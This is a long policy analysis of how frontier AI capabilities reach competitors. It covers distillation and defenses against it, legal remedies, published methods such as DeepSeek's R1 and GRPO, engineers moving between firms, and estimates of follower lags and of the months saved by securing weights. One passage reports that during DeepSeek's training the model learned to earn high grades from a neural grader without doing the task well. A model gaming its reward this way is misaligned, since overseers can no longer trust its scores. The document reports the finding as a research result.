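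Javaheri and colleagues also tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. Immediately after distillation, the altered traces made the student worse. After reinforcement learning, however, students trained on the two milder versions performed almost as well as one trained on normal traces, and better than one that had used reinforcement learning without a teacher. The harm lasted only at the highest strength, which made the teacher's answers too poor to sell. They think even a 10 percent loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. They tested only a very small student and teacher, but for now there is little reason to think this defense would stop a determined copier.

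Altering traces is also less useful to the leading developers, because they don't show customers the full traces. Doing the same to what customers do see would mean altering the product itself.

### Marks that appear in the student

A developer might instead mark its outputs so that it can recognize a model trained on them. A common kind of watermark uses a secret key to split the possible tokens in half at each step, and makes the teacher choose slightly more often from one half, which a reader won't notice. A student trained on enough of this text may learn the same preference, and anyone with the key can test for it.

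The test needs a lot of text. Suppose the student picks favored tokens 51 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. Measured in standard deviations above chance, the excess over *n* tokens is

*z* = (0.51 − 0.50) × √*n* ÷ 0.5.

With 10,000 tokens, *z* is 2, which happens by chance fairly often. With 100,000 tokens, *z* is about 6.3, which almost never happens by chance. Real text fits this calculation less closely because neighboring tokens depend on one another.

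A watermark can't prevent distillation, but it could help with attribution in the campaigns that American companies have alleged. However, having another model rewrite the answers may remove the mark. A model may also have picked up the mark from chatbot text on the web, just as it may have learned there to call itself ChatGPT. If the developer reveals its key so that outsiders can check the result, copiers can use the key to remove the mark from then on. The developer might avoid this by letting a few independent experts repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement.

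### Selling to fewer customers

The surest way to keep outputs from copiers is to withhold them from sale. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected customers. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra widely but reserves its most powerful cyber functions for a small group, having rated the model's cyber capability Critical, the highest level in its framework.

Restricting a whole model protects its outputs much better than restricting some of its functions. OpenAI argues that student models can pick up offensive skills from harmless answers, so a copier who trains a model on answers from the version of Astra that everyone can buy might reproduce some of what the restricted functions can do.

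Even a small, trusted group can leak, as the theft of METR's API key showed. But a developer can investigate 50 customers far more thoroughly than millions, and can require them to protect their keys.

Restricting release gives up most of the market, so the developer earns less from a training run that cost just as much. Hospitals, small companies and independent researchers can't use the model, and neither can security teams outside the chosen group, though it could help them find flaws in their own software. The protection also ends when the developer puts the model on general sale, so restricted release makes more sense for a capability that is unusually dangerous, or that the developer needs mainly for its own research, than for an ordinary improvement.

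### What the law protects

It is not clear what a developer can do when someone ignores its ban on training competing models. Tiwari (2026) argues in *Learning or Extraction?* that no existing area of American law fits distillation well.

Copyright is the weakest option for protecting outputs. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. A person who contributes enough to an AI-assisted text may have rights in it, but that person would normally be the customer, not the company that made the model.

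Trade secret law might protect outputs better. Tiwari points to *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants had 43 million insurance quotes copied from a public website. Anyone could request a quote, but the court reasoned that using a bot to collect more than a person feasibly could might still be improper. Someone copying an AI model also collects far more answers than an ordinary user would read. But an API is meant for automated use, and its owner has agreed to sell the answers. Tiwari considers it an open question whether copying within that permission could ever be improper. The alleged campaigns are easier to condemn, because they used false identities and evaded regional restrictions.

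A developer can sue a direct customer for breach of contract, but someone who bought conversations from a data broker may never have agreed to its terms of use. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, concerns unauthorized access, and a paying customer with a valid account generally has authorization. Winning in an American court may achieve little against a company whose staff and assets are in China.

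Tiwari wants Congress to write a narrow rule aimed at the method and scale of extraction. Scale would be hard to define, because the *s1* experiment got a large improvement from only 1,000 examples, while a company might legitimately buy millions of answers to serve its own customers. A rule against false accounts and deliberate evasion would be easier to apply and less likely to catch American companies that distill models with permission.

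The US government can also punish foreign companies without a lawsuit. It can put a company on the Entity List, after which exporters need a license to send it specified American goods and technology. This could seriously hurt a developer that depends on American chips, though it would not by itself close any proxy accounts. China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models, so listing a Chinese developer could also harm American companies.

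Distillation is only partly a technical problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says the public has good reason to care about it, but that solving it is ultimately a technical question. Better classifiers, however, wouldn't settle whether a cloud provider must check its customers, or what happens to a company that buys stolen conversations.

### Whether distillation is still uncontrolled

In 2023 it was fair to call model outputs "uncontrolled", because API terms prohibited using them to train competing models but hardly anyone had proposed a way to prevent it. The description no longer fits hidden reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies can find and ban large networks of accounts, and both report that extracting reasoning traces has become much harder.

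It is still close to true for visible answers. A patient copier can buy them through intermediaries, collect them slowly and use reinforcement learning to make up for some of what is missing. Neither company has published a test showing that its defenses make the resulting student model much weaker. An outside team could test this by giving a skilled group a fixed budget, letting it collect whatever it could from a protected model without special access, and training the same student model with and without that material.

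## Published methods and researchers who change employers

Even if a frontier developer keeps its weights safe and does not sell its best model, competitors can learn from its papers and former employees which ideas work.

Knowing which idea works can save a company a lot of money. If one of ten equally promising ideas works, a company that tests them one at a time will need between five and six tests on average to find it, while a competitor that already knows the answer needs one. The competitor may not even need a paper, because a new product, such as a reasoning model, can show that an approach was worth pursuing.

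### What o1 revealed

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024. In the accompanying post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI explained that it had trained the model to reason before answering, using large-scale reinforcement learning. Accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, the mathematics competition that DeepSeek later used to test R1, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems and OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent. OpenAI published a few complete reasoning traces but hid the rest from users, partly for competitive reasons. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the size of the model.

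Developers following OpenAI did not need its algorithm. DeepSeek had published its own, GRPO, in February 2024. GRPO is a version of a method that OpenAI researchers had described in 2017, modified to need less computing. OpenAI's o1 added strong evidence that this kind of training was worth a lot of computing.

DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, and published R1 on January 20, 2025. Moonshot announced a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, the same day. Both companies may have started work before OpenAI's announcement in September 2024, so the announcement doesn't necessarily explain all of their speed. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, which would be another explanation, but DeepSeek's paper describes a way to get most of the result without a teacher model.

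### From a recipe to a working model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with the base model of V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. It supplied no worked solutions. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and for following the required format. GRPO then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

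advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. The older method needed a second network to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves computing.

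R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps, and reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The reinforcement learning used no reasoning traces from another model, so distillation alone is a poor explanation for the improvement. OpenAI's models may still have had some influence, since DeepSeek has said that V3's web data included answers those models had generated.

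R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started R1's training with thousands of readable examples and then did more reinforcement learning. It next fine-tuned the model on a selection of the model's best outputs and other text, and finished with reinforcement learning for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness.

The paper also explains why DeepSeek avoided the common method of using a neural network to grade answers to reasoning problems. DeepSeek found that during large-scale training, the model learned to get high grades without doing the task well, so the company used fixed rules instead. A company that reads this can avoid a failed training run, which may be as valuable as learning a method that works.

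DeepSeek published R1's weights, but not its training data or full training code. Within days, the hosting company Hugging Face began Open R1, a public project to rebuild the missing parts. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used similar reinforcement learning to teach a small model a number game for about $30 of computing.

Larger training runs were harder to reproduce. In March 2025, researchers from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Tsinghua University reported in *DAPO* that when they first applied GRPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored only 30 percent on the AIME. DeepSeek had reported 47 percent for the same base model, and the researchers suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details. After making several changes, they reached 50 percent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, and they released their code and data.

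If they were right about the missing details, anyone following the recipe without them would score about 17 points lower. But another team needed only two months to make up for the missing details and publish the result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes DeepSeek's procedure stage by stage.

### When the leaders stop publishing

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown contrast OpenAI's 2019 publication on GPT-2, which gave details of the architecture, data and algorithms, with its publication on GPT-4, which included almost none. They thought that by then better methods spread mainly when employees changed companies. Heim also co-wrote the 2022 warning about AGI theft.

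That was a reasonable judgment in 2023, but R1 complicates it. The leading American companies still published little about how they trained reasoning models, but DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, published a method that worked about as well. A method that several companies have found stays secret only until one of them decides to publish it. DeepSeek had reason to publish because a famous paper attracts researchers and customers.

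The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Six months is a long time when competitors may be only a few months apart. But Google may reveal a paper's main idea before the embargo ends by releasing a product that uses it.

Keeping methods secret also hurts scientists and small companies. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it. If every company kept its methods secret, each would have to repeat the others' failures. Any one company may still prefer secrecy, because it gets the whole benefit of its own secret while most of the harm falls on others.

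### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues offer a model of what happens when methods improve. A company invests *i* dollars in computing. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ stands for the hardware and *f*ₐ for the algorithms. Both improve over time, and this has two effects. A given level of performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had described the same pair of effects for methods that need less data.

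The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

To see how long a follower has to wait, suppose that a leader reaches some capability with an amount of computing *C*, and that better methods divide the amount needed by *g* every year. After *t* years a company needs only *C* ÷ *gᵗ*. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing can reach the same capability when *gᵗ* = 10, or after

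*t* = ln(10) ÷ ln(*g*) years.

Estimates of *g* differ widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes *g* roughly 3. Epoch AI, the research group where several of them worked, later estimated *g* at about 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, published an analysis titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

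| Estimate | *g* | Wait with half the leader's computing | Wait with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Epoch, later estimate | 6 | 5 months | 15 months |
| MIRI | 60 | 2 months | 7 months |

These estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary text, which mostly reflects pre-training. Epoch's later figure is based on benchmark scores, so it also includes gains from post-training. MIRI estimated how much less compute later models needed to reach a level that an earlier model had already reached. Developers of the later models know that the level is reachable and which tests people care about, and they can train on the earlier model's outputs. Some of the factor of 60 therefore probably comes from distillation rather than from published methods.

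Even a single estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues thought the halving time could be between five and 14 months. A tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings, so a follower with a tenth of the computing power would wait 17 to 47 months.

According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and researchers estimate that this alone should put China about 13 months behind. That would make *g* in the formula above about 13, which is between the extremes. The researchers may have used a different method, so this is only a rough check.

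The calculation also assumes that the follower's computing power stays the same. If its dollar budget stays the same instead, it can buy more computing power as chips get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years. At that rate, the 25-month wait would shrink to 19 months, and it would be shorter still if the follower also raised its budget.

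By the time the follower reaches the leader's old capability, the leader has moved ahead. The better methods that helped the follower also make the leader's original budget go ten times as far, and leaders have usually raised their budgets too. Pilz and colleagues expect the gap to close mainly where extra performance stops being useful, as with software that reads handwritten digits.

Leading developers' advantage matters less if the worry is one dangerous capability, because a group that can train a model that helps it make a biological weapon is dangerous even if others have better models. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models for defense, such as by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this would work as well in biology, where attackers may have a large advantage.

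Secrecy changes the calculation. Suppose that the leader makes all the improvements and each one reaches the follower *d* months later. The wait then becomes

*d* + 12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(*g*) months.

A six-month embargo that worked perfectly would thus lengthen the wait from 25 months to 31 if *g* is 3, or from 7 to 13 if *g* is 60. It would add less than six months if the follower discovered some of the improvements itself, as DeepSeek probably did.

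### The engineer who took the files

Linwei Ding's case shows what an employee can take and how hard it is to prove the motive. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to the indictment, he pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him escape immediate detection.

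While still at Google, Ding took part in investor meetings for one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document he circulated in November 2023. The document mentions experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said an intern used Ding's badge to make him appear to be in the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

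In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence and kept the others. The US Department of Justice had pointed to Ding's application to a talent program, in which he said he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But Mint dates the application to late 2023, and the judge was concerned with Ding's intent between May 2022 and April 2023, when he did most of the copying.

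Prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, 2026). The actual sentence was a year minus one day, with nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The prison term was still above the standard range of zero to six months. The government is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

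On October 19, 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus, a startup investor, had given Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised unspecified measures in return.

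The theft is much better established than any benefit to China's AI industry. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training models, but nobody has shown publicly that it came close to Google's. A company that wanted to copy Google's supercomputers would also need thousands of suitable chips. In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing, however, he described it as systematic and brazen.

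### What a new employer may ask

xAI tried to hold a competitor responsible for what a recruit might have brought along. In 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of the first engineers on its Grok chatbot, accusing him of taking confidential files on his way to a job at OpenAI. Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, notes that xAI sued OpenAI itself a month later. It claimed that Li and other former employees had taken secrets, including source code, to OpenAI.

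Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, let xAI try again, and dismissed it for good on June 15. According to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. The ruling did not decide the separate case against Li.

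One of Lin's reasons was that xAI, in her view, had treated questions about a recruit's past work as if they were the same as handing over secrets, according to the Turkish news report *ABD'de, xAI'ın "ticari sırlarını çaldığı" iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü* (Asan, 2026). This matters for the whole industry because every employer asks such questions. An engineer who answers "I worked on reinforcement learning for two years" has revealed something useful, but probably nothing that a court would protect.

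Copying files leaves evidence in logs and cloud accounts. An employee who explains a secret method to a new employer from memory can also break the law, but remembering leaves no such evidence, and the old employer may never find out. Even if a competitor soon starts using the same method, it could have found the idea in a paper or through its own experiments.

California law makes these moves easy. A statute from 1872 voids most contracts that stop people from doing lawful work, including the non-compete clauses that in many other places keep employees from joining competitors for a year or two. Since 2024 the state has refused to recognize such clauses even if an employee signed them elsewhere. Courts in some other states may also block a move because the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets in the new job, but a California appeals court rejected that theory in 2002.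 An AI researcher in San Francisco can therefore join a competitor within days of resigning, provided they don't take the old employer's files.

Britain allows reasonable non-compete clauses. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff there from joining competitors for up to a year while paying them. Some of what they knew would go out of date in that time.

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on noncompete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer industry around Boston, because engineers took ideas from company to company and started new companies. On this view, individual companies lose secrets but the region gains. The ban is much less attractive if those secrets could help someone build a dangerous model.

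### Where the researchers went

Meta recruited on a large scale in the summer of 2025, hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom had worked on reasoning models. It also agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to run a new superintelligence group. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim that people at Meta called exaggerated. By the end of August, at least two recruits had gone back to OpenAI.

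The money suggests that Meta thought experienced researchers were worth far more than papers, but it doesn't show how much of their value came from secrets. They were also very good at research, so a team might hire them for what they could discover next. It is also hard to credit them with any improvement in Meta's models, because Meta was buying enormous amounts of computing power at the same time.

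Some senior researchers have moved to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025, where he took charge of basic AI research. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December. Neither move depended on taking files, and American export controls on chips do little to stop people from changing jobs.

But DeepSeek got close to the frontier without many such recruits. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, many only briefly. Time at an American university wouldn't have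 given them access to OpenAI's unpublished methods.

The study doesn't show whether the few authors with foreign experience mattered more than their number suggests. But it is consistent with DeepSeek having relied on Chinese-trained researchers who could read everyone else's papers. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and a growing number of them stay there to work.

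### The dispute over algorithmic secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's alignment team, argued for strict secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He estimated that better algorithms were increasing efficiency about threefold a year. He also expected companies to run short of web text and need new methods, such as better reinforcement learning, which he said the leading American companies were already inventing without publishing. He thought that stealing these secrets would help China as much as having a computing cluster ten times larger, and that current security would not stop a spy. He therefore considered protecting algorithmic secrets even more urgent at the time than protecting weights.

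Aschenbrenner accepted that security would slow research. He argued that the United States would do better to work at 90 percent of full speed and keep its lead than to work at full speed and lose it to theft. One company acting alone would fall behind the others, so he wanted all of them to accept the delay.

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they fit in someone's head, take only a sentence or two to pass on, and researchers often change employers. If a company compartmentalizes its knowledge, fewer researchers look at each problem, and progress may slow. He suspects that the drawbacks of protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would be too great, but thinks some are worth protecting for a while.

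Brundage would rather concentrate on weights because the file is very large and few people need direct access to it, which are much the same reasons RAND gives. He also points out that algorithmic secrets are valuable only to someone with chips, which governments can control more easily than conversations. He argues that the most expensive models will still be worth stealing, in reply to those who say DeepSeek's success makes weights unimportant.

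The history of o1 supports both men to some extent. Aschenbrenner was right that the next important method would involve reinforcement learning, and OpenAI released o1, which used it, three months after his essay. DeepSeek published a comparable method four months later, so keeping the details secret delayed competitors only briefly once the product was out. But news reports had described a reasoning project at OpenAI called Q* in November 2023. If that project already used the main ideas behind o1, OpenAI had kept them from competitors for about ten months before it chose to announce them, which suggests that secrecy may work best before outsiders know there is something to look for.

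Aschenbrenner's comparison between working at 90 percent of full speed and having no lead at all is too favorable to secrecy. He assumes that without secrecy, spies would take everything at once, and that followers couldn't make the same discoveries themselves.

Slower research can also cancel the benefit of security controls over time. If new controls delay the spread of every idea by six months but slow the company's research by 10 percent, the company gains the six months once and loses about 1.2 months of progress every year. After five years, it has lost the whole gain against a rival that does its own research at an unchanged speed. If the controls halve the company's research speed, it loses the gain in one year. Brundage calls a slowdown of that size untenable, but says that most security measures slow research much less.

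The disagreement is partly about what counts as a secret. A company probably can't keep hundreds of researchers from repeating an idea as short as "reward correct answers and let the model work out how to reason". But Ding took more than 2,000 pages because nobody can remember the design of a supercomputer, and ByteDance's first attempt to follow DeepSeek's recipe fell 17 points short of DeepSeek's result. Large code bases, collections of training problems and detailed records of failed experiments are more like weights, since most of their value is in files. A company could restrict access to those files and watch for copying while leaving its researchers free to discuss ideas.

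## How much time does protecting weights buy?

Trailing companies usually match a new frontier model within months, and nobody has shown that any of them used stolen weights to do it. Several organizations have measured this lag.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI made the most general measurement, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

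To decide whether one model was significantly better than another, it recalculated the index on many random samples of the benchmark results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if the model won in at least 5 percent of the samples. When it required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, scored 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. Each score is uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro may have been level.

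In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as a model released almost seven months before it.

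DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the best model at hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best models on that test, although AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models from most of 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, gives the newer GLM-5.3 a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index in October 2026. The two organizations use different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap narrowed or widened between July and October.

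### Why equal scores can hide a gap

According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked them for their results.

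Part of the difference comes from which tests are public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 96. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can train its model toward a public test, deliberately or not. Public tests also tend to be older, and once every good model scores above 90 percent on a test, a much better model can score only slightly higher.

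CAISI combines its tests by treating the models as students taking an exam. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the model solves the task with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*)).

Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model an ability score. On CAISI's reporting scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. Their scores on a science test, which are only a few points apart, don't show how large this difference is.

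The table brings the measurements together.

| Comparison | Measured by | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, cyber only | AISI | 4 to 7 |
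| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |

Tests can also understate what followers' models are good for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. A customer who needs a bug fixed can use any model that can fix it, even if another model could fix a harder one. Likewise, an attacker can use any model that can break into a poorly defended company. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by the British and American institutes, K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but an attacker may need only one success.

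All these lags measure how long past leads lasted, as when GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, and don't show how long the next lead will last. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps it saw in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Which routes account for the speed

No known loss of weights explains these lags. LLaMA leaked in 2023 and Mistral's model in January 2024, and both were far weaker than the models the followers now release. An undetected theft might have helped someone, but distillation, publication and staff moves could be enough to explain the lags without it.

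Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might stay close to them. It could invent better methods, but the leaders probably have more of the best researchers and can run more experiments. It could copy the leaders' methods, but they can also copy its own. Distillation favors the follower more clearly, and the essay tentatively guesses that it cuts the computing power a follower needs severalfold, though probably less than tenfold. The evidence is patchy. For example, Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size using a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of how Ai2 made it.

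If distillation cut the computing needed by two-thirds, it would be equivalent to about a year of progress in algorithms at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, or seven months at Epoch's later rate. A follower four months behind would then have been 11 to 16 months behind without distillation. This rough calculation combines uncertain estimates and treats a narrow gain in programming as a gain in everything. Still, it suggests that distillation could matter a great deal even if it doesn't explain most of a model's ability.

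Nobody can say exactly how much each route contributes to the spread of capabilities, because the routes depend on one another. Distillation requires a good base model, which a company builds with published methods and experienced staff. If any of these were missing, the others would be less useful. A company that lost one route would also put more effort into the rest.

Stealing a model's weights avoids the delay of training a new model. Epoch AI points out that a company that knew exactly how a new model worked would still have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Figuring out what works also takes time. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

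### Putting a number on the months saved

Let *T* and *R* again be the months a rival needs with and without theft, and let *p* be its probability of stealing the weights under ordinary security. On average it will take

*pT* + (1 − *p*)*R* months.

If better security made theft impossible, the rival would take *R* months. The difference is what security buys:

time saved = *p* × (*R* − *T*).

With *p* at 0.3 and *T* at one month, security saves 1.5 months if the other routes take six months and 5.1 months if they take 18 months. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has a good estimate of *p*. The next table varies them, using the shortest, average and longest Chinese lags since 2023 as values of *R*.

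| Assumptions | Months saved if *R* = 4 | Months saved if *R* = 7 | Months saved if *R* = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1, *T* = 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| *p* = 0.3, *T* = 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| *p* = 0.3, *T* = 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| *p* = 0.8, *T* = 1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 10.4 |

The calculated time saved ranges from about nine days to more than ten months, and it doubles if the probability of theft doubles. A slower theft removes a larger share of the benefit when the other routes are fast. Raising *T* from one month to three removes two-thirds of the benefit if *R* is four months, but only about 15 percent if *R* is 14 months.

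An average can also mislead, because a theft either happens or it doesn't. In the example with a six-month *R*, the developer has a 70 percent chance of keeping its whole lead and a 30 percent chance of having only one month left. If it needs four months to test a dangerous model properly, that 30 percent chance matters more than the average saving of 1.5 months.

Real security lowers the probability of theft, *p*, but not to zero. Reducing *p* from 0.3 to 0.2 saves only half a month when *R* is six. Against a state's top-priority operation, a company might spend heavily and hardly change *p*. Any delay that the controls cause in the company's own research must also be subtracted from the time saved.

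The formula shows a connection between the routes. Suppose blocking distillation would raise *R* from 6 to 12 months, with *p* still at 0.3 and *T* still at one month.

| What the developer protects | Expected lead | Gain over protecting neither |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.5 months | None |
| Weights only | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Outputs only | 8.7 months | 4.2 months |
| Both | 12 months | 7.5 months |

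Protecting both weights and outputs delays rivals by more than the two separate delays added together. While distillation remains easy, it is a reason to stop worrying about theft, as people sometimes argue. But as developers get better at protecting outputs, stolen weights become more valuable to a rival that used to rely on distillation.

### What the thief still needs

A *T* of one month assumes a thief who has enough chips, knows the architecture and can build or steal the software that runs the model. How much the chips matter depends on what the thief wants. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so running one copy of the 2-terabyte model in the egress example takes at least 15 of them. Any state and many companies can easily get that many.

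Using one copy for an attack needn't be expensive either. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack its simulated network costs about $85 at the advertised prices of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A lack of chips would therefore not long delay someone who wants help with a few crimes.

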